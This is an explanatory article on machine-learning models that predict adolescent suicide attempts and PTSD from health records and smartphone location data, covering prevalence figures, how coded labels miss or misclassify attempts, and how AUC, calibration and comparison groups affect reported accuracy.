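# Machine-learning prediction of suicide attempts and posttraumatic stress in adolescents from health records and phone location

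## What the models predict and from what data

Machine-learning models fitted to data on past patients estimate how likely a person is to attempt suicide, or to have or develop posttraumatic stress disorder (PTSD). Most of the suicide models use records that hospitals and clinics keep during routine care. A smaller and newer group uses smartphone location data. Both kinds of model produce a number for each person, and clinics have to decide how to use it.

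A suicide attempt is an act of self-injury with some intent to die. Nonsuicidal self-injury, which lacks that intent, is far more common and is easy to confuse with an attempt in a chart or questionnaire. Studies that follow people by phone often use a broader outcome, the suicidal event, which includes attempts (even aborted or interrupted ones), suicide-related emergency visits and psychiatric admissions.

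### How common suicidal thoughts, attempts and deaths are

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) surveys a nationally representative sample of high school students every two years. In 2025, according to CDC's *Mental Health and Suicide Risks* (2026), 14% of students had seriously considered suicide in the past year, 12% had made a suicide plan and 6% had attempted suicide. Girls reported attempts more often than boys (8% compared with 5%). The share of students reporting an attempt was 9% in 2015, peaked at 10% in 2021 and has fallen since. CDC considers the drop since 2023 a real improvement but finds no significant ten-year trend.

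A second federal survey gives lower numbers. SAMHSA (2026), the US agency for mental health and substance use services, estimates that 10.3% of 12- to 17-year-olds had serious thoughts of suicide in 2025, 5.1% made a plan and 2.9%, or 738,000 adolescents, attempted suicide. Part of the gap must come from age, since SAMHSA includes 12- and 13-year-olds and CDC's high school sample mostly does not. The setting probably matters too, since students answer CDC's questions at school, while SAMHSA reaches adolescents through their households. In SAMHSA's survey, 11.2% reported nonsuicidal self-harm and another 5.6% did not want to say, which suggests how uncertain any self-reported figure in this field is.

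Deaths are much rarer than attempts. *U.S.A. Suicide* (2026), the American Association of Suicidology's compilation of final CDC data, lists 487 suicides at ages 10 to 14 in 2024 (2.3 per 100,000) and 2,106 at ages 15 to 19 (9.4 per 100,000). It puts attempts among 12- to 17-year-olds that year at 700,000, or about 270 for every death, even though the deaths cover a wider age range.

Researchers predict suicide attempts rather than deaths mainly because deaths are so rare. A model needs examples of the outcome to learn from, and at a rate of 9.4 per 100,000, a researcher would need a year of records on more than two million teenagers to find 200 deaths. A single hospital can record enough attempts to train a model. Su, Aseltine and colleagues (2020), in *Machine learning for suicide risk prediction in children and adolescents*, found 180 patients with an attempt among 41,721 patients aged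 10 to 18 at one children's hospital in Connecticut.

The substitution has a cost, because the people who attempt suicide and the people who die by it are not the same mix. Across all ages in the United States there are about three female attempts for each male attempt, and almost four male deaths for each female death. Of the 180 patients in Su and colleagues' data, 143 were girls. A model fitted to such data learns mostly what precedes an attempt by a girl, and nobody should assume that it would find the boys who are most likely to die. (Among the youngest the death rates have converged: FOX 10 Phoenix's *Girls’ suicide rate among ages 10 to 14 soars, study finds* reports 2.28 per 100,000 for girls and 2.38 for boys in 2024, from a paper in *JAMA Pediatrics*.)

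How common attempts are also depends on the setting and the period studied. The base rate, which is the share of a population that has the outcome in that period, was 0.43% over five years of records in Su and colleagues' hospital. It was 2.5% over a follow-up of six months to two and a half years in *Screening and Risk Algorithms for Detecting Pediatric Suicide Risk* (2025), a study of 19,653 emergency department patients aged 10 to 18 in one northeastern state. Both figures count only attempts that reached medical care, and many do not. In CDC's 2025 survey, 6% of students reported an attempt, but only 1% reported an injury from an attempt that a doctor or nurse had to treat.

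Even so, *Emergency Department Visits for Suspected Suicide Attempts* (Singichetti, Cammack and colleagues, 2026) reports 207,028 such visits by 12- to 17-year-olds between 2021 and 2025, a quarter of the total and more than any other age group. In 2025, suspected attempts made up 78.9 of every 10,000 emergency visits in this age group.

### Why clinicians want help

*Risk factors for suicidal thoughts and behaviors* (Franklin et al., 2017) pooled 365 studies from 50 years of research. Each study had measured possible risk factors in a group of people, then followed them to see who became suicidal. The studies supplied 3,428 estimates for factors that included demographic traits, psychiatric symptoms, earlier self-injury and biological markers. Any single factor predicted only slightly better than chance, and prediction had not improved over the 50 years.

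Franklin and colleagues tested factors one at a time, so their finding is narrower than it may sound. *Suicide risk assessment* objects that therapists form an impression of a patient from many facts at once, never from one or two alone. Machine learning is an attempt to combine many facts by calculation. The failure of single factors is therefore a reason to try machine learning, but not evidence that it works.

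The other motive is opportunity, since many young people who die by suicide had recently been in contact with health care, often for something other than their mental health. KFF Health News' *Preteen Suicide Rates Rose About 8% Each Year From 2008-22, Study Finds* cites research in which most young Americans who died by suicide had no mental health diagnosis. Asking patients about suicidal thoughts helps only if they disclose them, and Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Performance of Machine Learning for Suicide in Adolescents*, point to earlier work in which adolescents often confided such thoughts to friends instead of parents or professionals. A score computed from existing data doesn't require disclosure, but the records of a teenager who has never been diagnosed with or treated for a mental health problem contain little information about their mental health.

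### Posttraumatic stress disorder

A psychiatric diagnosis of PTSD requires exposure to actual or threatened death, serious injury or sexual violence. The person must have gone through the event, witnessed it or, in some cases, learned that it happened to someone close. The symptoms fall into four groups: reliving the event in memories, nightmares or flashbacks; avoiding reminders of it; lasting negative changes in mood and beliefs; and staying on edge, with poor sleep, irritability or a strong startle response. Under the standard American criteria, the symptoms must last more than a month and cause real distress or interfere with daily life.

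Distress is common in the first days after a traumatic event, but for most people it fades and they do not develop PTSD. Prediction is attractive because a hospital cannot offer trauma therapy to every injured teenager it treats and has no simple way to tell who will need it. PTSD cannot be diagnosed until symptoms have lasted a month, so a model that uses data from the week of the injury can only predict the disorder, while one that uses data from six months later may be detecting a disorder that is already there.

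### What a health record and a location log contain

A health record is the electronic file that a clinic or hospital keeps on a patient. Its structured part has fixed fields for age, sex, visit dates and types, diagnoses, prescriptions, and laboratory test results. Clinicians or billing staff enter diagnoses as codes from the International Classification of Diseases, in which F32, for example, stands for a depressive episode. The unstructured part is free text, such as a psychiatrist's notes. Su and colleagues used only structured data and turned most of it into yes-or-no facts about whether the patient had ever had a particular diagnosis, drug, or abnormal test result.

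Staff create health records to treat patients and bill for care, so the records are uneven as research data. A teenager with asthma may have a hundred entries, while a healthy teenager may have almost none. The records usually omit care given at other hospitals. The absence of a depression diagnosis can mean that the patient was well or that nobody asked about it.

A phone's location log is much simpler, a long list of times and coordinates. The phone estimates its position from satellite signals, nearby Wi-Fi networks and mobile masts, and an app with the user's permission stores the result every few minutes, usually with an estimate of the error. Researchers call this passive sensing, because the user does nothing after installing the app. They then reduce the list to daily summaries, such as distance travelled, number of places visited, or how closely one day resembles the next. One common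 summary is homestay, the time a person spends at home. To calculate it, researchers assume that home is where the phone is on most nights, and add up the hours the phone spends within a set distance of that spot.

The location log records where the phone goes, not mood. Researchers hope that withdrawal, sleeplessness or avoidance will change a person's movements enough to show in the log, but influenza, school holidays and leaving the phone at home also affect the recorded locations.

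### How a model turns data into an alert

The researcher starts with past patients whose outcomes are known. Each patient becomes a row in a table, with a column for every fact and a final column, the label, that holds the outcome: 1 for an attempt, 0 for none. A fitting procedure then searches for the weights on the facts that best reproduce the labels. In logistic regression, the method Su and colleagues used and among the simplest, the estimated risk $p$ for a patient with facts $x_1, x_2, \dots$ is

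$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b_0 + b_1x_1 + b_2x_2 + \dots)}}$$

where the $b$'s are the weights. Take an invented model with $b_0 = -5$, a weight of 1.5 for a diagnosis of depression and 0.7 for an antidepressant prescription. A patient with neither gets a risk of 0.7%. A patient with both gets 5.7%. More elaborate methods let the facts interact in complicated ways, but they too take in a row of facts and give out a score.

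Next the researcher tests the fitted model on patients who were not in the training data, since a model can match its training data closely by picking up chance patterns. Someone then has to choose a threshold, the score above which the system flags a patient. That choice depends on how many flagged patients a clinic can see and how bad it is to miss a patient at risk, so it can't be made from the data alone.

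### Measuring how good the score is

Suppose a hospital scores 1,000 adolescents, and 20 of them attempt suicide over the next year. These numbers are invented.

| | Attempt | No attempt | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 12 | 98 | 110 |
| Not flagged | 8 | 882 | 890 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the outcome whom the model flags, here 12 of 20, or 60%. Specificity is the share of people without the outcome whom the model does not flag, here 882 of 980, or 90%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who have the outcome, here 12 of 110, or 11%. Positive predictive value matters most to a clinician who sees an alert, and it falls as the outcome gets rarer even when sensitivity and specificity stay the same.

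Accuracy, the share of all patients the model classifies correctly, is nearly useless here. The model in the table classifies 894 of 1,000 patients correctly, while a rule that never flags anyone classifies 980 correctly but misses all 20 patients who should be flagged. *Meta-analysis of the strength of exploratory suicide prediction models* cites a review of 17 models that found much the same pattern, with good overall classification but almost no ability to predict a future suicide.

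Lowering the threshold would catch more of the 20 patients who attempted suicide but wrongly flag more of the 980 who did not, so sensitivity and specificity describe a model at only one threshold. The AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarizes performance across all thresholds. Pairing each of the 20 with each of the 980 gives 19,600 pairs. If the patient who attempted suicide has the higher score in 16,660 of them, the AUC is 0.85. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The AUC cannot be calculated from the table because it depends on patients' scores, not just on whether they were above the threshold.

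The AUC also depends only on the order of patients' scores. If the predicted risks were correct, halving them all would make them wrong without changing the AUC. Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and observed rates. If the 110 flagged patients have an average predicted risk of 11%, the model predicts that about 12 will attempt suicide, which matches the 12 who did. If their average is 30%, it predicts 33, nearly three times the actual number. Calibration can also worsen over time. Singichetti and colleagues found that suspected suicide attempts among 12- to 17-year-olds fell from 99.6 per 10,000 emergency visits in 2021 to 73.3 in 2024, then rose to 78.9 in 2025. Other things equal, a model that matched the 2021 rates would have overstated the risk ever since.

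### Who, when, and who already

A high AUC can mean that a model identifies people at raised risk over the coming months or years, the days on which a given person's risk is high, or people who already have the condition. Papers often conflate these three tasks.

It matters a good deal whether a model predicts who is at risk of suicide or when they are at risk. *Passive Sensing in the Prediction of Suicidal Thoughts and Behaviors* notes that first suicidal thoughts often come years before an attempt, while the step from thought to act often takes only days or hours. A health record changes when the patient has an appointment, perhaps twice a year, so it may well identify a teenager who needs closer care, but it is little help in predicting whether that teenager is in danger tonight. Phone data arrive all day, so researchers hope to use them to predict the timing.

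Su and colleagues built models for "prediction windows" from 0 to 365 days. The window is the minimum gap between the last data the model may use and the suicide attempt, so the 60-day model predicts an attempt 60 days or more after the visit, rather than within 60 days. A good result with a short window shows that recent data help to identify who is at risk, but not that the model can predict when an attempt will happen.

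Recognising a condition that is already present is called detection, and it is generally easier than prediction. Of the 42 studies of adolescents in Liu and colleagues' review, 9 were cross-sectional, meaning the researchers collected the predictors and the outcome at the same time. If a student reports low mood and an attempt last spring on the same questionnaire, a model can link the two even though nothing shows that the low mood came first.

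The outcome varies as much as the timing. Only 9 of the 42 studies predicted suicide attempts alone. Sixteen combined attempts with suicidal thoughts, 7 used thoughts alone, 7 used nonsuicidal self-injury, and 3 combined self-injury with attempts. This classification is open to question because Liu and colleagues list Su and colleagues' model under attempts combined with thoughts, whereas Su and colleagues describe their outcome as suicide attempts, identified from combinations of diagnosis codes.

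## Checking how records identify a suicide attempt

Few hospitals keep a reliable list of their patients' suicide attempts, so researchers have to identify attempts from entries that staff wrote for other reasons. The rule they choose determines which patients are labeled as having attempted suicide, and therefore affects both the model's fitted weights and its reported accuracy.

### From diagnosis code to label

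The easiest method is to search for self-harm codes. Coders must record whether an injury or poisoning was accidental, self-inflicted, inflicted by someone else or of undetermined cause. Codes for self-inflicted injury cover nonsuicidal self-injury as well as attempts, and they depend on what the clinician wrote down. *Detecting Uncoded Self-Harm in Veterans’ Electronic Health Records* (2026) notes that when the intent is unclear, staff often code the event as accidental. The record of a teenager who calls an attempt an accident may therefore contain no self-harm code.

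Some researchers also count codes for undetermined intent as suicide attempts. This captures some attempts that would otherwise be missed, but it also includes accidents. Whichever codes researchers choose, they can't use them to determine a teenager's intent if nobody recorded it.

Another option is to combine entries, either by requiring two signs of an attempt or by accepting any one of several. Edgcomb, Tseng and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing Detection of Children With Suicide-Related Emergencies*, compared these approaches using 600 mental health visits to emergency departments by patients aged 10 to 17. Clinicians read the notes and found suicidal thoughts, preparations, an attempt or nonsuicidal self-injury in 284 visits. Of those, 70% had a suicide-related diagnosis code, and 45% had a suicide-related chief complaint, the reason for the visit that a nurse enters on arrival. Accepting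 either entry identified 77% of the 284 visits, while requiring both identified only 38%. The looser rule wrongly included only 5 of the other 316 visits.

The codes look precise here only because the outcome was so broad. Only 42 of the 203 visits with a suicide-related code were for a suicide attempt, largely because the list of codes includes one for suicidal thoughts. Treating every listed code as an attempt would therefore have been wrong about four times in five. Another 11 attempts had no listed code.

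### Reading the charts

A slower method is to have experts read each patient's chart. Walsh, Ribeiro and Franklin (2018) did this before fitting their model in *Predicting suicide attempts in adolescents with longitudinal clinical data and machine learning*. Experts reviewed the charts of adolescents with self-injury codes in the records of Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee between 1998 and 2015. They judged that 974 had made a nonfatal suicide attempt and classified the other 496 as "other self-injury", so about a third of the 1,470 coded adolescents were not confirmed attempters.

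The true share may be higher. The Mental Elf's *Predicting suicide attempts in adolescents*, a commentary on the study, counts 2,247 adolescents with self-harm codes, which leaves 777 in neither group. Confirmed attempts make up 66% of the two groups combined, but 43% of everyone with a code.

ACAMH's *Machine learning approach predicts suicide risk*, a summary from a British child mental health association, gives the patients' age as under 18 and describes the second group as having harmed themselves without suicidal intent. That description may be too simple, judging by the team's earlier study of adults (Walsh, Ribeiro and Franklin, 2017), in which two suicide researchers read each record independently. They counted any direct, nonfatal self-injury with more than zero intent to die as an attempt, and noted the date of the latest one. They agreed on 95% of cases and settled the rest by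 discussion. Of 5,167 adults with self-injury codes, 1,917 (37%) were left out of the attempt group. Some had injured themselves without suicidal intent, some had had accidents, and some had intent that the researchers could not establish. Leaving unclear cases out of the attempt group makes it more likely that everyone in it had attempted suicide, but it also leaves some real attempts among the comparison patients.

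High agreement between readers shows that they applied the definition consistently, but they can still be wrong because both read the same notes. If the clinician never asked about intent, both will probably reach the same wrong answer. A review that starts from coded patients can remove people who were wrongly included, but it misses anyone who attempted suicide and never received a code.

### What codes leave out

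Finding those patients requires reading the charts of people without codes too. Edgcomb and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Pediatric Emergency Service Use for Suicide and Self-Harm*, did so for 3,828 patients aged 6 to 17 who came to two emergency departments in Southern California with mental health problems between October 2017 and October 2019. They used each patient's latest visit, which gave them 28,861 clinical notes. Two trained annotators labelled every visit, agreeing on 96.5% of them, and child psychiatrists resolved the disagreements. In all, 1,760 visits (46%) involved suicidal thoughts, preparations, an attempt or nonsuicidal self-injury, and 301 of these involved an attempt.

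The team then tested how well random forests, models that combine the votes of many decision trees, could reproduce the human label from different parts of the record. They set aside 724 visits to develop the text methods and used the other 3,104 for cross-validation, in which every visit is used in turn as test data.

| Data given to the model | AUC |
|---|---|
| Self-harm codes and chief complaint | 0.865 |
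| Codes and chief complaint, plus mental health diagnoses | 0.934 |
| Codes and chief complaint, plus answers to suicide screening questions | 0.935 |
| All structured data | 0.965 |
| Notes, by general sentence matching | 0.956 |
| Notes, scored by a large language model | 0.962 |
| Notes, by medical sentence matching | 0.970 |
| All structured data, plus medical sentence matching | 0.970 |
| All structured data, plus language-model scores | 0.977 |

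Sentence-matching software compared each sentence with the five most similar sentences that people had already labelled. The language model, Meta's LLaMA, scored each note from −3 (suicidal thoughts or self-injury definitely absent) to +3 (definitely present), and the researchers kept the highest score for each visit.

Most of the improvement came from using the rest of the structured record, which a hospital can do without text-reading software. Because the annotators based their labels on the notes, a high AUC for a model using those notes shows that it can reproduce the annotators' reading, but not that the notes were complete. The models detected only what had brought a patient in that day, and the label did not separate suicide attempts from suicidal thoughts. The researchers did not check calibration or test the models in another health system.

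Codes and chief complaints worked much less well for some patients than for others. The AUC was 0.902 for girls and 0.817 for boys. Among boys aged 6 to 12 it was 0.753, and among Hispanic boys of that age 0.684. It was 0.896 for patients with depression, but 0.736 for those with autism and 0.718 for those with psychotic disorders. For patients with intellectual disability it was 0.568, which is little better than guessing, but only 66 patients in the full sample had an intellectual disability, so this figure is very uncertain. Adding the other structured data and the language-model scores cut the gap between the best and worst demographic groups from 0.285 to 0.100. The AUC remained lower for patients with psychotic disorders (0.867) and disruptive disorders (0.858).

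Codes and chief complaints also miss a larger share of the relevant visits by younger children. *Electronic Health Record Phenotyping of Pediatric Suicide-Related Emergency Department Visits* (Edgcomb, Olde Loohuis and colleagues, 2024) examined 2,702 visits from the same health system and period. A suicide-related code or chief complaint was present in 59% of the relevant visits by 6- to 9-year-olds, 69% at ages 10 to 12, 88% at 13 to 15 and 83% at 16 and 17. The samples almost certainly overlap, so this is not independent confirmation. One likely reason for the age difference is that some clinicians doubt that a young child can understand death, and record an unspecified injury or an impulse control disorder instead.

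These gaps probably explain a little, but not all, of why girls outnumber boys in the data behind many models. In the 600 visits from Edgcomb and colleagues' 2023 study, codes were present in 75% of the relevant visits by girls and 63% of those by boys. In Su and colleagues' hospital, 143 of the 180 patients with attempts were girls. If the same rates held there, correcting for them would still leave more than three girls for every boy.

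A much larger estimate of missing codes comes from adults. *Detecting Uncoded Self-Harm in Veterans’ Electronic Health Records* covers 1,329,120 US veterans, about 90% of them men, with records from 1999 to 2019. Only 1.85% had a code for self-harm. The researchers treated everyone else's history of self-harm as unknown and used a model to estimate each person's probability of having one. Four reviewers then read the charts of 97 veterans without codes, chosen to span the range of estimated probabilities, and found documented self-harm in 39. After adjusting the model to match these findings, the researchers estimated that codes captured only 23% of the self-harm documented in the records (95% confidence interval, 18% to 32%).

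That percentage should not be applied to teenagers. It covers self-harm at any time in life, with or without suicidal intent, including some from before the veterans enrolled. Veterans' hospitals also receive funding per enrolled patient rather than per service, so their staff have less reason to code everything. The estimate is based on only 97 charts. Still, the chart review showed that reviewers can miss evidence of self-harm, a problem that applies to patients of any age. In 11 of the 39 positive charts, at least one of the four reviewers overlooked the evidence, even though they had search tools and spent between 25 minutes and two hours on each chart.

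### Attempts that no record holds

Even a perfect reading of every chart would miss some attempts, which would then be labeled 0. Many adolescents receive no treatment after an attempt, and others go to a hospital whose records the researchers do not have. Some receive care but hide what happened, perhaps because they feel ashamed or fear losing privacy or having to stay longer in hospital.

Asking patients in confidence is one way around this. For *Identification of suicidal behavior among psychiatrically hospitalized adolescents* (2019), Carson, Mullin and colleagues surveyed patients aged 12 to 20 on a psychiatric ward in Massachusetts, without showing the answers to parents or clinicians. Of the 73 who had notes from the year before admission, 27 reported a suicide attempt in the past 12 months. The team converted 9,415 notes into standard medical concepts, trained a random forest on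 58 patients and tested it on the other 15.

The model correctly flagged 5 of the 6 patients who had reported an attempt, but wrongly flagged 7 of the 9 who had not. It therefore classified 7 of the 15 correctly, whereas labelling every patient "no attempt" would have been right for 9. The AUC was 0.68, but with so few patients it could easily have been much higher or lower. The result gives no good reason to think the model would help on a ward, although Carson and colleagues describe it as a modest success. They also could not tell whether the model was detecting past attempts or predicting new ones, because the survey did not ask for dates.

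The label is the more useful part of the study. Carson and colleagues cite a British survey in which 20% of adolescent patients reported self-harm that was missing from their clinical records. They also cite a study in which adolescents under-reported self-harm compared with hospital admission data. Because records and questionnaires each miss some self-harm, the best label would use both. *Prediction of suicide attempts*, a study of 1,818 adults who came to an emergency department with psychiatric problems, combined health records with surveys one month and six months later. Only 1,102 patients completed the first survey and 1,220 the second, so the researchers had to rely on health records for the rest.

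### How wrong labels distort a model

Suppose that patients with a given set of facts $x$ have a true risk $p(x)$ of attempting suicide. Let $s(x)$ be the share of their attempts that receive a code, and $f(x)$ the share of patients with no attempt who receive one anyway. The chance that such a patient has a 1 in the label column is

$$q(x) = s(x)\,p(x) + f(x)\,\bigl(1 - p(x)\bigr)$$

A model trained on codes learns $q$, although the clinic wants $p$. If there are no false codes and $s$ is the same for everyone, the model underestimates every patient's risk by the same factor but still ranks patients correctly.

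In practice, $s$ varies. In the 600 visits that Edgcomb and colleagues reviewed for their 2023 study, a code or chief complaint identified 84% of the relevant visits by girls and 69% of those by boys. If attempts followed the same pattern, a girl and a boy who each had a true risk of 5% would get predicted risks of 4.2% and about 3.5%. At a threshold of 4%, the system would flag the girl but not the boy.

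Even a low rate of false codes matters because so few patients attempt suicide. Suppose 20 of 1,000 adolescents attempt suicide, and 70% of them receive a code for an attempt, but so do 0.5% of the other 980. That would give 14 correct labels and about 5 false ones, so roughly a quarter of the patients labeled as attempts in the model's training data would not have attempted suicide.

Wrong labels also distort a model's test results. The invented model in the previous section flagged 12 of 20 adolescents who attempted suicide and 98 of 980 who did not. Suppose the records contain a suicide attempt code for 15 of the 20 who made an attempt, and for 10 who did not. If the coding errors are unrelated to the model's scores, the model will flag about 9 of the 15 and 1 of the 10. The researcher would then report a sensitivity of 10 out of 25, or 40%, instead of the true 60%. About 3 adolescents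 whom the model correctly flagged would count as false alarms because their attempts were not coded.

The error can also make the model look more accurate than it is. If the model flags 12 of the 15 coded attempts and none of the 5 without codes, and there are no false codes, its reported sensitivity is 80% but its true sensitivity is still 60%. This is likely when patients whose attempts were not coded differ from those whose attempts were, for example because they are younger or have no diagnosis of depression. Testing on more patients will not show the problem if their labels come from the same codes. Researchers can estimate the size of the error by reading a random sample of charts, as long as the sample includes patients without codes.

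### A coded attempt is not a death

Even with perfect labels for attempts, these models would not predict deaths. Walsh and colleagues' adolescent study used nonfatal attempts as its outcome, and their adult study excluded everyone who had died by suicide. Penfold and colleagues trained their model to predict an attempt within 90 days of a visit, although their paper is titled *Predicting suicide attempts and suicide deaths among adolescents following outpatient visits*. A young person who dies in a first attempt without reaching a hospital may have no self-harm code, and a label based only on hospital codes would then record that person as having made no attempt.

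Earlier self-injury is associated with the risk of death, and researchers can study the link directly. The National Child Mortality Database's *Self-injury and other predictors of suicide deaths among children* (2026) describes a case-control study in England that compares children who died by suicide with children who did not, with self-injury as one of several possible risk factors. In most models built from health records, the outcome is a coded self-injury rather than death, so even a high AUC doesn't show how many of the young people who later die the model would have flagged.

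## Building a suicide model from health records

After choosing a label, researchers must decide whose records to use, which dates to predict from, and how to turn the entries into numbers. These decisions can change the AUC more than the choice of algorithm does. The three models for adolescents by Walsh and colleagues, Su and colleagues, and Penfold and colleagues differ on nearly all of them.

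| | Walsh and colleagues | Su and colleagues | Penfold and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | One medical center, 1998–2015 | One children's hospital, 2011–2016 | Seven health systems, 2009–2015 |
| Ages | Under 18 | 10 to 18 | 13 to 17 |
| Each row of data | A patient | A patient | A visit |
| Patients with an attempt | 974 | 180 | 3,875 (17 fatal attempts) |
| Dates | Counted back from the attempt | Counted back from the attempt | Counted forward from each visit |
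| Method | Random forest | Logistic regression, adding predictors one by one | Penalized logistic regression |
| AUC | 0.83 to 0.97 | 0.81 to 0.86 | About 0.80 after mental health visits, 0.84 to 0.86 after primary care visits |

Each team measured the AUC on different patients, with a different label and a different way of choosing dates, so the AUCs in the last row cannot be used to rank the models.

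### Choosing the patients and dates

A predictive model needs a prediction date, when a clinic would calculate the score. The predictors come from the look-back period before that date, and the label comes from the follow-up period after it.

Penfold and colleagues used 1,417,880 outpatient visits by 256,823 adolescents. Each visit was either to a mental health specialist or to a primary care provider who recorded a mental health diagnosis. The model predicted risk at the time of the visit because that is when a clinician can act on a score. It used up to five years of prior records to predict outcomes over the following 90 days. The outcome was a code for self-harm or for an injury of undetermined intent, or a suicide in state death records.

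Suppose a girl has visits on January 10, March 1 and March 20, and attempts suicide on April 15. Each visit becomes one row in the data. The January visit gets the label 0 because the attempt came 95 days later, and the two March visits get the label 1. The model can therefore learn from changes in one patient's risk over time as well as differences between patients.

Training on every visit counts patients with many appointments many times. In Penfold and colleagues' data, 16,901 visits were followed by a suicide attempt within 90 days, an average of more than four visits for each adolescent who attempted suicide. Sheu, Sun and colleagues warn in *An efficient landmark model for prediction of suicide attempts* (2023) that this approach can bias a model toward patients who use more health care.

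Repeated visits can also make the test less reliable. If the girl's visit on March 1 is in the training data and her visit on March 20 is in the test data, the model is partly tested on a patient it was trained on. Penfold and colleagues used 65% of the data for training and 35% for validation. Their 167,029 training patients and 89,794 validation patients add up to the total number of patients, which indicates that no adolescent was in both groups.

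Penfold and colleagues stopped follow-up when a patient left the health system's insurance plan, because they could no longer see what happened to that patient.

Old attempts can also look like new ones, because staff may enter the same code again at a later appointment. To reduce this problem, O'Reilly, Fazel and colleagues, in *Evaluating Machine Learning for Predicting Youth Suicidal Behavior*, studied 34,528 patients aged 9 to 18 at mental health clinics in Stockholm and counted only suicides and hospital admissions for attempts between 6 and 12 months after treatment ended. The gap makes each event more likely to be new, but it excludes the first six months after treatment from the main analysis. Sheu and colleagues used a much shorter gap, ignoring any self-harm code within five days of an earlier one.

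A longer look-back period adds information only if the patient has a long record, and many adolescents do not have one. A short period may be enough. Sheu and colleagues tried periods from six months to the patient's entire history, and their models performed well even with short ones, although most of their patients were adults.

### Turning records into predictors

Penfold and colleagues recorded each type of diagnosis in three yes-or-no columns, covering the past 90 days, the past year and the past five years. A patient diagnosed with drug abuse four months ago has the values 0, 1 and 1. The columns therefore preserve some information about when a patient was diagnosed.

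The team also used scores from the PHQ-9, a nine-item depression questionnaire whose last item covers thoughts of death or self-harm. Only 7% of the training visits had a score, so they added columns for missing answers. In total they had 149 predictors and 164 interactions. An interaction is a column that combines two facts, such as being a girl and having a depression diagnosis, so that the pair can have its own weight.

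The columns in Su and colleagues' data show only whether a fact ever appeared in a patient's record, so a prescription from last week counts the same as one from four years ago. The researchers tested all two-way interactions between columns and dropped them because they made the predictions worse. Most combinations were too rare among the 180 patients who had attempted suicide to be informative.

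A column for "ever" also tends to contain more 1s for patients with longer records, even if they are no sicker. Sheu and colleagues corrected for this by counting the days on which each type of diagnosis appeared and using

$$\log(\text{count} + 1) - \log(\text{years of records})$$

as the predictor. Two diagnoses in one year then give a higher value than two diagnoses in five years.

### Fitting the model and selecting predictors

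With hundreds of predictors and few attempts, ordinary logistic regression gives weight to chance patterns, and the model then does worse on new patients. Penalized logistic regression reduces the problem by making large weights costly. The fitting procedure looks for the weights $b_j$ that minimize

$$-\sum_i \bigl[y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\bigr] + \lambda \sum_j |b_j|$$

where $y_i$ is the label in row $i$ and $p_i$ is the predicted risk. The first part is large when predicted risks fit the labels badly. The second part grows with the size of the weights, and $\lambda$ determines how much that counts. A predictor keeps its weight only if it improves the fit by more than the penalty costs.

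The lasso penalizes the absolute values of the weights, which sets many of them to exactly zero and so selects predictors as the model is fitted. Ridge regression penalizes the squares of the weights, which shrinks them without removing any predictor. The elastic net combines the two penalties.

Penfold and colleagues used the lasso to select predictors, with cross-validation to help set the penalty. Because the lasso shrinks even the weights it keeps, they re-estimated those weights without a penalty, using a method that accounts for repeated visits by the same patient. The final model had 53 predictors for mental health visits and 29 for primary care visits.

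Su and colleagues selected predictors by forward selection, which starts with an empty model and keeps adding the predictor that most reduces prediction error until performance in cross-validation stops improving. Their models had 11 to 19 predictors on average. For comparison, they fitted lasso models, which had AUCs between 0.81 and 0.86, the same range as the forward-selection models.

Each decision tree in a random forest splits the patients into two groups using whichever fact best separates those who attempted suicide from those who did not, then splits each group again in the same way, and so on. One final group might contain girls over 14 with a recent psychiatric admission, and the share of them who attempted suicide is the tree's estimate for any similar patient. A single tree overfits easily, so a forest averages the estimates of hundreds of trees, each grown on a random sample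 of patients, with a random subset of facts available at each split. Researchers do not have to specify interactions in advance, because a fact can matter in one branch and not in another, but they cannot read a forest as a list of weights.

The rarity of attempts also complicates fitting. O'Reilly and colleagues had 284 events in 43,278 treatment periods (0.66%), and they repeated the rows with events until these made up 40% of the training data. This helps when the rare group would otherwise have little effect on the fit, but it also raises the predicted risks. In the test data, their logistic regression with nine predictors gave about 60% of patients a risk above 10%. If those risks were right, at least 6% of treatment periods would have ended in an event, about nine times the actual rate. Sheu and colleagues kept only one in twenty of the outpatient visits without an event, but they avoided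 inflating the risks by giving each of those visits twenty times the weight.

### Keeping the test data separate

A test is fair only if the test patients did not influence the model, including the choice of predictors. Su and colleagues put 90% of their patients in a training set and 10% in a test set, and repeated the procedure ten times with different random splits. Before fitting the model, they discarded every candidate predictor that had no statistical association with suicide attempts.

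The main text of their paper places the screening after the split but mentions the training set only for the next step, the fitting, so it is unclear whether the screening also used the test patients. If it did, predictors that happened to match the attempts in the test set were more likely to be kept, and the reported AUCs are somewhat too high. The effect may be small, since the screening was only a first filter, but its size can't be determined from the AUCs.

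The test sets were also very small. Each had 18 patients with attempts, 10 percent of the 180, and only 6 for predictions from data at least a year old. Repeating the split ten times makes the average steadier but does not add patients.

Walsh and colleagues evaluated their model with an optimism adjustment instead of setting aside a test group. The adjustment estimates how much better a model performs on its own training data than it would on new patients, and subtracts the difference. This is a recognized form of internal validation that uses scarce data efficiently, but Penfold and colleagues count the lack of a separate test group as a weakness of the study.

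### How the comparison group changes the AUC

Walsh and colleagues compared the same 974 adolescents who had attempted suicide with three different groups of patients. They made each comparison at several points, from a week to two years before the attempt.

| Comparison group | Patients | AUC, 720 days before | AUC, 7 days before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other self-injury | 496 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Depressive symptoms | 7,059 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
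| General hospital patients | 25,081 | 0.94 | 0.97 |

Changing the comparison group shifted the AUC by 0.11 or 0.12, while predicting one week before the attempt instead of two years before added only 0.02 or 0.03.

The reason is easiest to see with a single yes-or-no fact. If a share $a$ of the patients with attempts have it, and a share $b$ of the comparison patients, then

$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{a - b}{2}$$

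Any model that uses mental health diagnoses gets a higher AUC when few patients in the comparison group have one. Suppose, using invented figures, that 80% of adolescents who attempt suicide have a mental health diagnosis. If only 10% of general hospital patients have one, because many came in with a broken arm or appendicitis, the diagnosis alone gives an AUC of 0.85. If the comparison group is instead patients with other self-injury, and 75% of them have a diagnosis, the AUC falls to 0.525, barely better than guessing.

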